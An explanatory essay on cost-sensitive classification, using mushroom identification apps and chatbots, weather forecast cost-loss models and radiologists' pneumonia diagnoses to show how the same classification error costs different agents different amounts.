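# Why the Same Classification Error Costs Different Agents Different Amounts

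## How a wrong label becomes a cost

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as photographs of mushrooms into "poisonous" and "edible", or card payments into "fraudulent" and "legitimate". Every classifier makes mistakes, and some mistakes are often worse than others. A doctor who misses a cancer, for example, does far more harm than one who suspects cancer in a healthy patient. But the most common way to grade a classifier is to count its mistakes, which treats them all as equally bad. *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* (Ling and Sheng, 2008) points out that most classification algorithms rest on the same assumption, because they aim for the lowest error rate.

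The harm also depends on who uses the label. An *agent* here is any person, organisation or machine that acts on a classifier's output and bears the consequences. Two agents can receive the same wrong label for the same mushroom, and one spends a minute correcting a file name while the other eats the mushroom and suffers liver failure. The computer scientist Charles Elkan gave the standard account of how to weigh such errors, which requires only a two-by-two table and school algebra.

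### From photograph to loss

A user gives a mushroom app an input, usually a photograph. A neural network assigns a probability to each species it can identify, and the app reduces those probabilities to a label, the name on the screen. The user then eats the mushroom, leaves it where it is, or files the picture. That action and the mushroom's actual species together produce an outcome, which carries some loss or gain for the user. In the apps on sale, the network produces a ranked list of probabilities, as the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times reported in *Mushroom foragers warned against using AI apps for identification*, but the user sees only a single name, with no indication of how uncertain it is.

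In 2026, a family in China picked wild mushrooms on a hike and checked them with an identification app, which labelled them "non-toxic", according to the Global Times report *Boy almost dies after family eats poisonous mushrooms*. They cooked and ate the mushrooms, and their nine-year-old son developed acute liver failure. He recovered after eight days in hospital. The wrong label would have done no harm if the family had thrown the mushrooms away regardless of the app's result.

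A wrong label does an agent no harm if the agent would have done the same thing on seeing the right one, because the outcome is the same. In 2026, the company Quesma tested AI models on 1,040 photographs of 55 European species. The models correctly named the hornbeam bolete, an edible species, in only 9% of answers, but in 73% they named another edible species. They correctly named the death cap, *Amanita phalloides*, in 46% of answers, but mistook it for something edible in 17%. The models misnamed the bolete more often, and someone compiling a catalogue of species has more reason to be concerned about those errors. A forager who would eat either edible species loses nothing by that mix-up and should worry about the death cap.

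One label can also affect more than one action. The 2026 medical review *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* warns that identification apps may create false reassurance, which can lead people to eat a toxic mushroom and to put off seeing a doctor.

### Two errors, four costs

Two classes are enough for the mathematics. The *positive* class calls for precaution (here, poisonous) and the *negative* class does not (here, edible). A *false positive*, or false alarm, is a negative case labelled positive, and a *false negative*, or miss, is a positive case labelled negative.

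An agent's costs can be listed in a table called a *cost matrix*. The usual notation is C(i,j), the cost of predicting class i when the true class is j, where 1 is positive and 0 is negative.

| | Mushroom is edible | Mushroom is poisonous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treat as edible | C(0,0) | C(0,1), false negative |
| Treat as poisonous | C(1,0), false positive | C(1,1) |

The row headings read "treat as" because each row stands for an action. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) equates predicting a class with acting as if it were the true one. The costs can be money, wasted time or the severity of an illness.

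The agent chooses the row without knowing the column. All it has is p, the probability that the mushroom is poisonous. So it weights the two entries in each row by the probabilities of their columns and adds them up, which gives the *expected cost* of that row, and it takes the row where this is lower. Treating the mushroom as poisonous is the right choice when

(1 − p) × C(1,0) + p × C(1,1) ≤ (1 − p) × C(0,0) + p × C(0,1)

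Moving the edible terms to the left and the poisonous terms to the right gives

(1 − p) × [C(1,0) − C(0,0)] ≤ p × [C(0,1) − C(1,1)]

The bracket on the left is what a false alarm costs over and above the correct decision about an edible mushroom. The bracket on the right is what a miss costs over and above the correct decision about a poisonous one. The two sides are equal at one value of p, the *decision threshold*:

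p* = [C(1,0) − C(0,0)] / [C(1,0) − C(0,0) + C(0,1) − C(1,1)]

Above p* the agent does best to treat the case as positive, below it as negative, and exactly at p* it makes no difference. Dividing top and bottom by the false-alarm bracket gives a form that is easier to remember:

p* = 1 / (1 + cost ratio)

The *cost ratio* is the cost of a false negative divided by the cost of a false positive, each measured against the correct decision. The probability threshold for predicting positive is 0.5 if the two errors cost the same, and 0.1 if a false negative costs nine times as much as a false positive.

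So it can be right to act as if a class were true when it probably isn't. Elkan illustrates this with a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, since it may prevent further fraud. Refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyed customers. Approving a legitimate payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. On those figures the threshold for refusing a $50 payment comes out at about 0.23, and for a $1,000 payment at about 0.04. The bank should refuse a $1,000 payment that is 95% likely to be honest. (This also means that a single agent need not have a single threshold. It can have a different one for every case.)

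### Which cost matrices make sense

Elkan considers a cost matrix reasonable only if the wrong label costs more than the right one, whatever the true class is: C(1,0) > C(0,0) and C(0,1) > C(1,1).

Suppose the condition on false positives fails and the other holds. A walker who dislikes mushrooms loses nothing by leaving an edible one behind, so C(1,0) is no higher than C(0,0), and he should leave every mushroom he meets. If only the condition on false negatives fails, the agent should treat every case as negative. Either way, one row costs at least as much as the other in both columns, so the agent never needs to choose it. The classifier's output can't change what such an agent does, so its errors cost the agent nothing. When both conditions fail, a case Elkan leaves to the reader, the inequality reverses, and the agent should treat a mushroom as poisonous when the probability of poison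 is *low*. In practice, this probably means that someone has swapped the rows of the cost matrix.

When the conditions hold, multiplying all four entries by the same positive number does not change p*, because the number appears in every term of the fraction and cancels. A forager would make the same choices if they counted in cents instead of dollars, or if everything about mushrooms mattered ten times as much to them. The threshold therefore depends only on how bad an agent's two errors are relative to each other, so two agents with the same threshold can lose very different amounts from the same mistake.

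Adding a constant to all four entries doesn't change any decision either. Ling and Sheng show that the constant can even be added to one column alone, because the agent has no control over which column it is in. The cost of both correct decisions can therefore be set to zero, leaving only the two error costs to write down.

The shortcut can produce wrong totals, though, as Elkan found in a well-known dataset of German loan applicants. Its published cost matrix assigns 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the two correct decisions. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash flow whoever the applicant was, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The 1 is a missed profit and the 5 is an actual loss, so they are measured from different baselines. If there are four applicants, one for each cell of the matrix, the bank earns 1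 from the good borrower, loses 5 on the bad one, and ends up 4 down. If all four borrow and repay, it ends up 4 ahead. The two results differ by 8, but the matrix gives total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

The slip doesn't change which loans the bank should grant, because correcting it only adds a constant to one column and leaves the threshold for refusing at 1/6. It does distort the totals, which matters to anyone comparing losses across groups of applicants.

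### Three agents and one mushroom

Here are three agents who use the same mushroom classifier. Their costs are inventions, for illustration only.

A photographer labels the mushrooms she finds as poisonous or edible, and either mistake embarrasses her, a loss of 1 unit. A forager loses 1 unit, a meal, when he throws away an edible mushroom, and 1,000 units when he eats a poisonous one. A toxin laboratory buys mushrooms labelled poisonous. It loses 20 units on each edible one it buys, but only 1 unit when it passes over a poisonous one, because it can find another.

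Now the classifier gives a mushroom a 3% probability of being poisonous.

| | Photographer | Forager | Toxin laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of a false positive | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Cost of a false negative | 1 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cost ratio | 1 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| Decision threshold | 0.5 | about 0.001 | about 0.95 |
| Expected cost of treating it as poisonous | 0.97 | 0.97 | 19.40 |
| Expected cost of treating it as edible | 0.03 | 30 | 0.03 |
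| Best choice | file it as edible | leave it | don't buy it |

The forager should leave a mushroom that has a 3% chance of being poisonous, because eating it would lose him 30 units on average to save a meal worth less than 1. At the same 3%, the photographer and the laboratory should both treat the mushroom as good. At 70%, the photographer should file it as poisonous, but the laboratory should still keep its money, since spending it would waste 6 units on average, while holding back would lose 0.7. All three should treat the mushroom as poisonous only above about 95%.

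Suppose the app hides the probability and shows "edible" whenever it is below 0.5. That cut-off suits the photographer exactly, but it is wrong for the forager between 0.001 and 0.5, and for the laboratory between 0.5 and 0.95. If all three act on the label and the 3% mushroom turns out to be poisonous, the photographer and the laboratory lose 1 unit each and the forager loses 1,000.

*Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which teams submitted models to identify fungi from the records of a Danish citizen-science project. The organisers set a penalty of 100 for classifying a poisonous species as edible and 1 for the reverse, which implies a threshold of about 0.01. They also scored the same models in other ways. One score gave a penalty of 1 for any wrong species name, and another added this to the penalty for confusing poisonous and edible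 species. Another score, for biologists looking for species new to the collection, gave a penalty of 10 for missing an unknown species and only 0.1 for flagging a known one as unknown.

One team came first on every score, but the ranking below it depended on the costs. The team word2vector beat stefanwolf on species names, 0.38 to 0.417 (lower is better), but lost to it on poison costs, 0.268 to 0.194, because its model mistook 9.73% of the poisonous observations for edible ones, against 6.73% for stefanwolf's. (The paper's discussion gives 2 to 2.5% as the rate of this error for all teams, but in the plotted results those are the rates of the harmless error, mistaking edible for poisonous, and only that reading is consistent with the scores.) Which of the two models is better therefore depends on what it is used for. None of the teams tuned its decisions to each of the cost functions.

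### How often apps get mushrooms wrong

Hodgson and colleagues (2023), in *A comparison of the accuracy of mushroom identification applications using digital photographs*, tested three phone apps on pictures of 78 specimens that people had sent to a poisons centre and a botanic garden in Victoria, Australia, in 2020 and 2021. Three researchers ran each app independently, and an expert mycologist identified the specimens. Picture Mushroom correctly identified 49% of all specimens and 44% of the poisonous ones, while Mushroom Identificator and iNaturalist each identified 35% overall. Mushroom Identificator did better on death caps, with 67% correct compared with Picture Mushroom's 60%. The confidence intervals are too wide to rank the apps (0 to 100% for the best overall score), but all three often made errors. The researchers had also seen poisonings increase after apps identified poisonous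 species as edible. The Czech broadcaster ČT24 reported in *Aplikace označila jedovatou muchomůrku za jedlou* that a Prague hospital treated a patient who had eaten a death cap because an app identified it as edible.

Those apps are now several years old. A test published in 2026 in *npj Science of Food* covered 12 tools, using more than 100 photographs of nearly 60 species. The best tool still failed in almost 15% of cases, according to iDNES.cz's *Aplikace na houby v telefonu se v testech umí splést*, and the worst failed in more than 90%, according to the South Gippsland Sentinel-Times.

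Figures like these show how often an app gets the name wrong, which would matter to the photographer if she catalogued by species. iDNES.cz distinguishes between asking an app "What could it be?" and asking it "Can I eat it?" Someone asking the second question needs to know how often the app calls a poisonous mushroom edible. The Quesma test comes closer to measuring that. Centrum.cz reported in *Chatbot říká, že je houba jedlá* that even the best models in the test called 11 to 12% of the poisonous mushrooms edible, and Grok 4.6 called 28% of them edible.

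To compare that rate with the forager's threshold, suppose that one mushroom in ten in some wood is poisonous (another invented figure) and that the model recognises every edible mushroom, which is generous. Out of 1,000 mushrooms, the model labels 900 edible ones and 11 poisonous ones "edible", so a mushroom with that label has an 11 in 911 chance of being poisonous, or about 1.2%. This is roughly twelve times the invented forager's threshold, and it is also above the 1% threshold that follows from the costs in Picek and colleagues. A forager with either threshold should not eat a mushroom on the strength of the label alone. If he never does, he loses nothing from the model's mistakes and gains nothing from its correct answers. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* notes that the French food-safety agency ANSES also advises against eating a mushroom that only a phone app has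 identified.

In that test, the models had to reply with only a list of Latin names. In a follow-up after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Quesma showed nine models 360 photographs of poisonous species and let them answer freely. The names were no more accurate, but a wrong one usually came with a warning not to eat the mushroom. A user who heeds the warning won't eat the mushroom, so the wrong name does them no harm. Only one dangerous mistake came with no warning at all, when Gemini 3.8 Flash identified a brown roll-rim, which is deadly, as a shiitake.

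## Different goals: one forecast, many users

People use the same weather forecast for very different purposes. On the same night, an orchard owner might lose a year's fruit to frost while a neighbour who grows hardy vegetables loses very little. Meteorologists' standard model of such differences dates back to at least 1922, according to Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*. They have applied it to millions of forecasts whose outcomes are known.

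### The cost-loss model

Meteorologists call an agent a *user*. A user can protect against an event such as frost. Protection costs C whether or not the frost comes. Without protection, the user loses L if there is a frost and nothing otherwise.

| | No frost | Frost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Don't protect | 0 | L |
| Protect | C | C |

If the probability of frost is p, going without protection costs p × L on average, while protecting always costs C. The user should therefore protect when p is greater than C/L, the *cost-loss ratio*.

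This is the general decision threshold in another notation. The table is a cost matrix in which C(0,0) is 0, C(0,1) is L, and both entries in the "protect" row are C, so the formula for p* gives C / (C + L − C), which is C/L. This cost-loss ratio differs from the cost ratio, which divides the extra cost of a miss by the extra cost of a false alarm. A user who correctly protects before a frost still pays C, so a miss costs only L − C more than the correct decision. A false alarm costs C more, so the cost ratio is (L − C)/C. A cost-loss ratio of 0.1 therefore gives a cost ratio of 9, and a lower cost-loss ratio makes a miss worse relative to a false alarm.

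Protection doesn't always prevent the whole loss. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) adds a loss that the user suffers in any frost, protected or not. This unavoidable loss doesn't affect the decision, so L includes only the loss that protection would prevent.

Few studies have worked out these ratios for real businesses. Richardson lists four, and the last column here shows their results converted to cost ratios.

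| Decision | Cost-loss ratio | Cost ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drying raisins | 0.03 | about 32 |
| Protecting orchards | 0.02 to 0.05 | 19 to 49 |
| Loading fuel onto aircraft | 0.01 to 0.12 | about 7 to 99 |
| Gritting roads in winter | 0.125 | 7 |

Like the forager, all of these users should act when the event is still unlikely.

The model simplifies by assigning a number to every consequence and assuming that a user cares only about average expense over many occasions, so it ignores any dislike of risk.

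### What a yes/no forecast is worth

Suppose the forecast is a plain yes or no. Its value to a user depends on what the user would have done without it. Someone who knows only how often frost occurs has two sensible policies, always protecting or never protecting, and will choose the cheaper one. Richardson defines the value of a forecast, V, as the saving it makes over that policy, divided by the saving a perfect forecast would make. A perfect forecast therefore has a value of 1, and a forecast no better than the cheaper fixed policy has a value of 0. If the value is negative, the user would do better to ignore the forecast.

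Write a for the user's cost-loss ratio and s for the base rate, the share of occasions on which the event happens. The hit rate, H, is the share of events for which the forecast was yes. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of non-events for which it was also yes. Counting all expenses in units of L, the average expense per occasion is

- min(a, s) under the cheaper fixed policy, since protecting always costs a and protecting never costs s;
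- sa with a perfect forecast, because the user protects only when the event is coming;
- a × [Hs + F(1 − s)] + s(1 − H) with the real forecast, since the user pays a after every yes and 1 for every miss.

Subtracting and dividing gives

V = [min(a,s) − Fa(1−s) + Hs(1−a) − s] / [min(a,s) − sa]

In this invented example, frost comes on 200 of 1,000 nights. The forecast predicts frost on 160 of those 200 nights and on 80 of the 800 nights without frost, so s is 0.2, H is 0.8 and F is 0.1. Protecting their crops for a night costs two growers €100 each.

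| | Vegetable grower | Orchard owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from one unprotected frost | €400 | €5,000 |
| Cost-loss ratio | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Better fixed policy | never protect | always protect |
| Expense of that policy over 1,000 nights | €80,000 | €100,000 |
| Expense when following the forecast | €40,000 | €224,000 |
| Expense with a perfect forecast | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Value of the forecast, V | 0.67 | −1.55 |

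The forecast is right on 88% of nights for both growers. By following it, the vegetable grower halves his expenses and gets two-thirds of the saving that a perfect forecast would bring. The orchard owner also pays €24,000 for 240 nights of protection, but the 40 missed frosts cost her another €200,000, so she would do better to ignore the forecast and protect every night.

This forecast can help only users whose cost-loss ratio is between about 5% and 67%. Frost follows 160 of the 240 yes forecasts (67%) and 40 of the 760 no forecasts (about 5%). Users with a ratio below that range should protect even after a no, and users with a ratio above it should not protect even after a yes.

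Richardson shows that the value V is highest for a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the base rate, where it is H − F (0.7 in the example). For that user, always protecting and never protecting cost the same, so knowing the base rate doesn't help them choose between the two. At higher or lower ratios, one of these fixed policies becomes harder for the forecast to improve on.

### One forecast or fifty

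A forecasting centre can produce probabilities by running its weather model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The set of runs is called an *ensemble*. If it rains in 10 of 50 runs, the raw probability of rain is 20%. Each user can then apply their own threshold to that probability, whereas a single run gives every user the same yes or no.

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has compared its single forecast with its ensemble several times. One comparison used forecasts from the winter of 2001–02, made five days ahead, of more than 1 mm of rain in a day in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. The single forecast gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but users with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 gained nothing. All four trades in the table above have ratios below 0.2, although only some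 of them care about light rain. Richardson found that when each user applied their own threshold to the ensemble's probabilities, every user gained more than from the single forecast, and many more users gained something.

The value a user gets from a forecast depends heavily on the probability threshold at which they act. Richardson, in *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, looked at forecasts of unusually warm air over Europe, made six days ahead in January and February 1998. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 would have received 40% of the possible value by acting whenever the ensemble gave a probability of at least 10%, but none by waiting for a probability above 50%.

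The pattern has lasted even though forecasts have improved. Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014) compared ECMWF's ensemble with its more detailed single forecast for days with more than 5 mm of rain in Europe in the summer of 2014. Four and six days ahead, the ensemble was worth more at every cost-loss ratio, and the single forecast was worth nothing to users with high or low ratios. Richardson's *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* reports a similar result for seven-day temperature forecasts made with 50 runs in the winter of 2021–22.

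Zhu and colleagues at the National Centers for Environmental Prediction, part of the US weather and ocean agency NOAA, wanted to know whether to use computing time on one detailed forecast or on 14 coarser ones. Either option took roughly ten times as much computing as a single coarse run. They compared forecasts from April to June 1999 of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa. They divided the possible heights into ten equally likely bins, so each event, the height falling in a particular bin, had a base rate of 10%.

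For forecasts one day ahead, the ensemble was more valuable than the single forecast to most users, but not to those with cost-loss ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5. At three days ahead it was more valuable to nearly all users, and at five days or more it was more valuable to all of them. A four-day ensemble forecast did as well as a two-day single forecast on a summary score.

The ensemble did badly for users with very low cost-loss ratios. With 14 runs, the smallest nonzero share that can predict an event is one in 14, or about 7%. The researchers adjusted these shares using results from February 1999, but a lowest level remained. A user who needs to know whether the chance is above or below 2% can't find out from so few runs, so more runs would help that user more than most. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a theoretical study in which going from 10 to 50 runs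 helped users in general, but for rare events, going beyond 50 mainly helped those with low ratios. A finer-grained model also helped low-ratio users most in ECMWF's tests on 57 winter cases.

The ensemble's advantage comes partly from its choice of thresholds and partly from information that a single run lacks, such as which days are hard to predict. Zhu and colleagues examined this by plotting hit rates against false-alarm rates. Five days ahead, the single forecasts lay only slightly below the ensemble's curve, so most of the difference in their summary score came from the number of thresholds available. A forecaster can also use a single forecast's past errors to turn it into probabilities. Palmer and Richardson report that this makes the single forecast more valuable, but that the ensemble is still better several days ahead.

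These comparisons calculated what users would save if each one knew their cost-loss ratio and always acted on it, not what real users saved. They therefore show how much the possible benefits differ between users, and actual benefits are probably smaller.

### Beaches and campsites

In *Understanding how forecast users make decisions*, Rodwell, Richardson and colleagues examined whether people choose different probability thresholds for acting on a forecast. They asked 74 people at a Royal Meteorological Society event held at ECMWF to consider two scenarios, and published the full study in 2020. In one scenario, participants had to decide whether to go to the beach in five days' time, given a probability of warm, dry weather. In the other, they were at a campsite with a chance of dangerous winds the next day, and had to decide whether to pack up and leave. The researchers asked them to imagine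 each situation as it would apply to them, including who they would be with and how far from home, and recorded the probability at which each person would act.

Most participants would plan to go to the beach once the probability of good weather exceeded about 70%. They would generally leave the campsite at lower probabilities. Rodwell and colleagues concluded that a weather presenter should certainly raise the alarm at 30%. Interviews with members of the public gave similar distributions.

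The thresholds in the two scenarios are closer than they look, because the beach threshold is a probability of *good* weather and the campsite threshold is a probability of *bad* weather. A 70% beach threshold means accepting up to a 30% chance of a spoiled day. The spread of answers within each scenario is better evidence that people want different things, because everyone answering was considering the same event.

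Their reasons also differed. One participant said, "I love being on beaches, whatever the weather", while another hated sitting on the beach in the rain and had three children to take there. At the campsite, people weighed the disappointment of cutting a family holiday short against the guilt they would feel if someone got hurt. These are costs and losses in the model's sense, although they are not financial.

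But one person who chose a high threshold for leaving the campsite didn't really go camping, and imagined the family pulling together to stop the tent from blowing away. Rodwell and colleagues suspect such answers may come from inexperience with dangerous winds. If so, the high threshold comes from misjudging the loss, and someone who had been through a storm in a tent might choose a much lower one.

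This matters if a forecaster wants to work backwards from thresholds to goals. In *User-oriented forecast system development*, Rodwell, Hammond and colleagues (2021) explain that a person's threshold reveals their cost-loss ratio if they choose the action that is best for them. They judged that the participants in their experiment came close enough to doing so to use their thresholds as weights in a new forecast score, which counts users' expenses at the ratios they seem to have. The experiment can't show how close the participants came, because it involved 74 people making imaginary decisions, many of them probably more used to probabilities than the general public.

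### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Doctors make this kind of decision, and they differ widely even when the cases are alike. Much of the earlier research attributed these differences to preferences. For example, one doctor might worry more than another about missing a disease, and so diagnose it more often. On that view, guidelines that get all doctors to diagnose at the same rate should help.

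Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2022), tested this on radiologists looking for pneumonia in chest X-rays. They used 4.66 million X-rays taken between 1999 and 2015 and read by 3,199 radiologists. The X-rays came from emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which provides health care to US veterans. An X-ray normally went to whichever radiologist was on call, so among patients who came to the same place at similar times, the choice of radiologist was close to random. Differences between radiologists' results therefore could not simply come from some having sicker patients.

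For each radiologist, the researchers calculated a diagnosis rate, the share of patients diagnosed with pneumonia, and a miss rate, the share of all patients who went home without a diagnosis and then received one within ten days. Reassigning a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the patient's chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of miss rates would raise the chance of a missed case from 0.2% to 1.8%.

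If all radiologists were equally good at reading X-rays and differed only in how much they feared a miss, the more fearful ones would diagnose more patients and miss fewer cases. The miss rate would fall by at most one percentage point for each extra point on the diagnosis rate, because an extra diagnosis can prevent at most one miss. But in the data the miss rate rose by about 0.29 points for each extra point on the diagnosis rate. In the 44 local units where patients' ages were evenly spread across radiologists, it rose by 0.34. Differences in preference alone can't produce that result, so the radiologists must also differ in skill.

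A radiologist can diagnose more patients than a colleague with the same goals and still miss more cases. Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have pneumonia, and both diagnose anyone with at least a 13% chance of having it. The more skilled radiologist picks out 60 patients, 48 of whom have pneumonia. The less skilled one can only narrow the possible cases to a group of 200, of whom 40 have it. Each patient in that group has a 20% chance of pneumonia as far as she can tell, which is above the threshold, so she diagnoses all 200. She makes more than three times as many diagnoses as her colleague but misses 10 cases, while he misses 2.

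### Separating skill from preference

Chan and colleagues built a model to measure how much each factor matters, because the two rates weren't enough and they couldn't see false positives directly. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether the patient had pneumonia.

In the model, each patient has an underlying condition, and pneumonia is present when that condition passes a certain level. The radiologist sees a noisy signal of the condition and diagnoses pneumonia when the signal is above a cut-off. A radiologist's skill is the correlation between the signal and the condition, and their preference is their cost ratio. Each radiologist chooses the cut-off that minimises expected cost, given their skill and preference.

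A graph of hit rate against false-alarm rate can separate a radiologist's skill from his or her cost ratio. A radiologist moves along a curve by raising or lowering the cut-off. A more skilled radiologist has a higher curve, with more hits for the same number of false alarms. The slope at the radiologist's chosen point is the rate at which he or she trades false alarms for hits, which reveals the cost ratio. The researchers estimated that about 5.1% of the patients at risk had pneumonia, which let them place every radiologist on the graph.

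| | 10th percentile | Average | 90th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill (correlation with the patient's condition) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | 5.60 | 6.71 | 7.91 |
| Implied decision threshold | about 15% | about 13% | about 11% |

The last row, calculated as 1 / (1 + cost ratio), shows that most radiologists would act at very similar probabilities of pneumonia. They seem to disagree much less about the harm of a miss than the four trades in the weather studies do, which isn't very surprising, since radiologists all do the same job.

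The researchers then used the model to estimate what would happen if every radiologist had average skill but kept their own preferences. Variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 39%, and variation in miss rates by 78%. If they all had average preferences but kept their own skill, variation in diagnosis rates would fall by 29%, and variation in miss rates would not change significantly. The shares needn't add up to 100%, because each calculation removes one source of variation and leaves the other in place. Preferences therefore explain some of the variation in how often radiologists diagnose pneumonia, but hardly any in how often patients go home with it undetected.

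This changes what a hospital should do about the variation. Suppose a new rule limits the two invented radiologists to 60 diagnoses each. The less skilled one can't tell which of her 200 suspicious patients are sick, so she picks 60 and finds about 12 cases. Her false alarms fall from 160 to 48, but her misses rise from 10 to 38. If a miss costs 6.71 times as much as a false alarm, her total cost rises from about 227 to about 303, so she was right to diagnose as many patients as she did, given what she could see.

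Chan and colleagues found the same effect in their model. They imposed a single cut-off on everyone's signal, which gives all radiologists the same diagnosis rate. They chose the best cut-off for a society that weighs misses as the average radiologist does. False alarms fell, but misses rose, and society ended up worse off. A planner who assumed all radiologists were equally skilled would have predicted a modest improvement. Letting the cut-off vary with skill helped only a little. Having two radiologists read each X-ray and pool what they saw did much better, closing 35% of the gap between current practice and error-free diagnosis, though this is an upper limit because it assumes the two readers' mistakes are independent.

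A common cut-off could still do more good than training radiologists if society viewed the two errors very differently than they do, because the radiologists' preferences would then be the main problem.

### Can a threshold reveal a goal?

An agent that acts at a low probability may have a lot to lose from a miss, but it may also be poor at telling cases apart, like the less skilled radiologist, or be making a mistake. If either of the last two explanations is right, we can infer little about differences in goals from differences in behaviour.

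The radiologist study answers the part about skill well. Patients were assigned almost at random, which largely rules out the explanation that some radiologists had sicker patients. The miss rates show that preferences alone can't explain the differences between radiologists, and this finding doesn't depend on the detailed model. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021), a later version of the paper, explains that if one radiologist has both a higher diagnosis rate and a higher miss rate than another, the first must be less skilled.

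The size of each radiologist's preference is less certain, because it depends on the assumed shape of the signals and on radiologists knowing how skilled they are. The abstract of *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) reflects this uncertainty, claiming only that skill and preference "may be partially identified", whereas the earlier working paper left out "partially". The main results held when the researchers changed the sample and several assumptions. For example, a patient who returned to a hospital outside the veterans' system would not be recorded as a miss, so they repeated the analysis using only patients who relied heavily on that system and reached the same conclusions.

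Their design is much less able to separate mistakes from preferences. A radiologist who misjudges her own skill will choose the wrong cut-off for her goals, and the model will record the difference as a preference. The researchers acknowledge this, and they count outside incentives as preferences too. A bad cut-off does the same damage to patients whatever caused it, so the cause doesn't matter for judging a policy. But anyone who uses the estimated costs as a statement of what radiologists value might be copying a radiologist's mistake.

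The cost-loss ratios for the four trades are better evidence on this point because they come from studies of financial costs and losses, not from inferences about a grower's anxiety. They range from 0.01 to 0.125, so one user's probability threshold for acting should be more than twelve times another's, even if both have the same forecast and neither makes a mistake.

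## Different environments: base rates, stakes and safety nets

The same classifier can cost an agent ten times as much in one place as in another, even if the agent's goals never change. In an invented example, a clinic screens people for a disease using a test with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. Compared with the correct decision, a miss costs the clinic 50 units and a false alarm costs 1. The clinic uses the test in two towns, one where 10% of people have the disease and one where 0.1% do.

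### Common and rare diseases

| Per 1,000 people | Base rate 10% | Base rate 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People with the disease | 100 | 1 |
| Cost of misses | 500 | 5 |
| Cost of false alarms | 45 | about 50 |
| Total cost of following the test | 545 | about 55 |
| Cost of treating everyone as healthy | 5,000 | 50 |
| Cost of treating everyone as sick | 900 | 999 |
| Chance that someone with a positive result is sick | 67% | 1.8% |

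Misses make up more than 90% of the cost in the first town and less than 10% in the second. The most useful improvement to the test would therefore be a higher hit rate for the first town and a lower false-alarm rate for the second.

In the second town, the clinic would do slightly better without the test. Its cost ratio of 50 gives a decision threshold of 1/51, or about 2%, and even people who test positive have only a 1.8% chance of being sick. At this cost ratio, the test is worth following only when the base rate is between about 0.11% and 16%. Above 16%, even people who test negative have more than a 2% chance of being sick, so the clinic should treat everyone as sick.

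The threshold of 2% is the same in both towns because it depends only on the costs. But the cut-off on a raw score has to move. Many tests measure something like the concentration of a protein in the blood, and someone has to choose the level that counts as positive. Bayes' rule turns a measurement into a probability, and it is simplest when written with odds:

odds of disease after the result = odds of disease before it × likelihood ratio

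A test result's likelihood ratio is how many times more common it is among sick people than among healthy ones. The clinic should act when the odds that a patient is sick, given the result, are better than 1 to 50. In the first town, the odds start at 1 to 9, so any result with a likelihood ratio above 9/50, or 0.18, is enough, including some results that are more common in healthy people. In the second town, the odds start at 1 to 999, so the likelihood ratio has to be above about 20. A positive result on the original test has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.05, or 18, which is slightly too low.

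A classifier's probabilities can go wrong in the same way. If the clinic fits a model in the first town and uses it in the second, the model's outputs will be far too high, because the disease is much more common in the first. To correct them, the clinic must multiply the odds by 0.009, which is the odds of disease in the second town (1/999) divided by the odds in the first (1/9). An output of 69% then becomes a probability of about 2%, so 69% is the right cut-off for the uncorrected outputs. If the clinic kept its cut-off at 2%, it would flag people whose real chance of disease was about 0.02%.

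This correction works only if sick people in both towns produce the same range of results, and healthy people in both towns do too. If patients in the second town come in earlier in the disease, the test may miss more of them, so the clinic will have to measure the hit rate again.

The rarity of a class is easily confused with the cost of misclassifying it. *Input dependent misclassification costs for cost-sensitive classifiers* (Hollmen, Skubacz and Taniguchi, 2000) explains that changing fixed costs has the same effect on decisions as changing the base rate. People therefore sometimes invent a high cost for missing a rare class so that the classifier doesn't ignore it. This often works, but it leaves out the real costs. In the paper's experiments on telephone fraud, a false alarm cost 1 and a miss cost 1 divided by the assumed base rate. The resulting classifier seemed overly sensitive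 when the assumed rate was very low.

In the clinic's second town, that rule would set the cost of a miss at 1,000 instead of 50. The higher cost would almost exactly cancel the low base rate, so the clinic would flag anyone whose likelihood ratio was above about 1, when the right threshold for its real costs is 20.

*No Need for Ad-hoc Substitutes* (2025) recommends grading classifiers by expected cost, partly because the calculation can use the base rate in the setting where people will use the classifier. That rate may differ from the one in the test data.

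### Stakes that differ from case to case

In fraud detection, the cost of an error varies from payment to payment, as it did for the bank in Elkan's example. Researchers call such costs *example-dependent* because each case has its own cost matrix.

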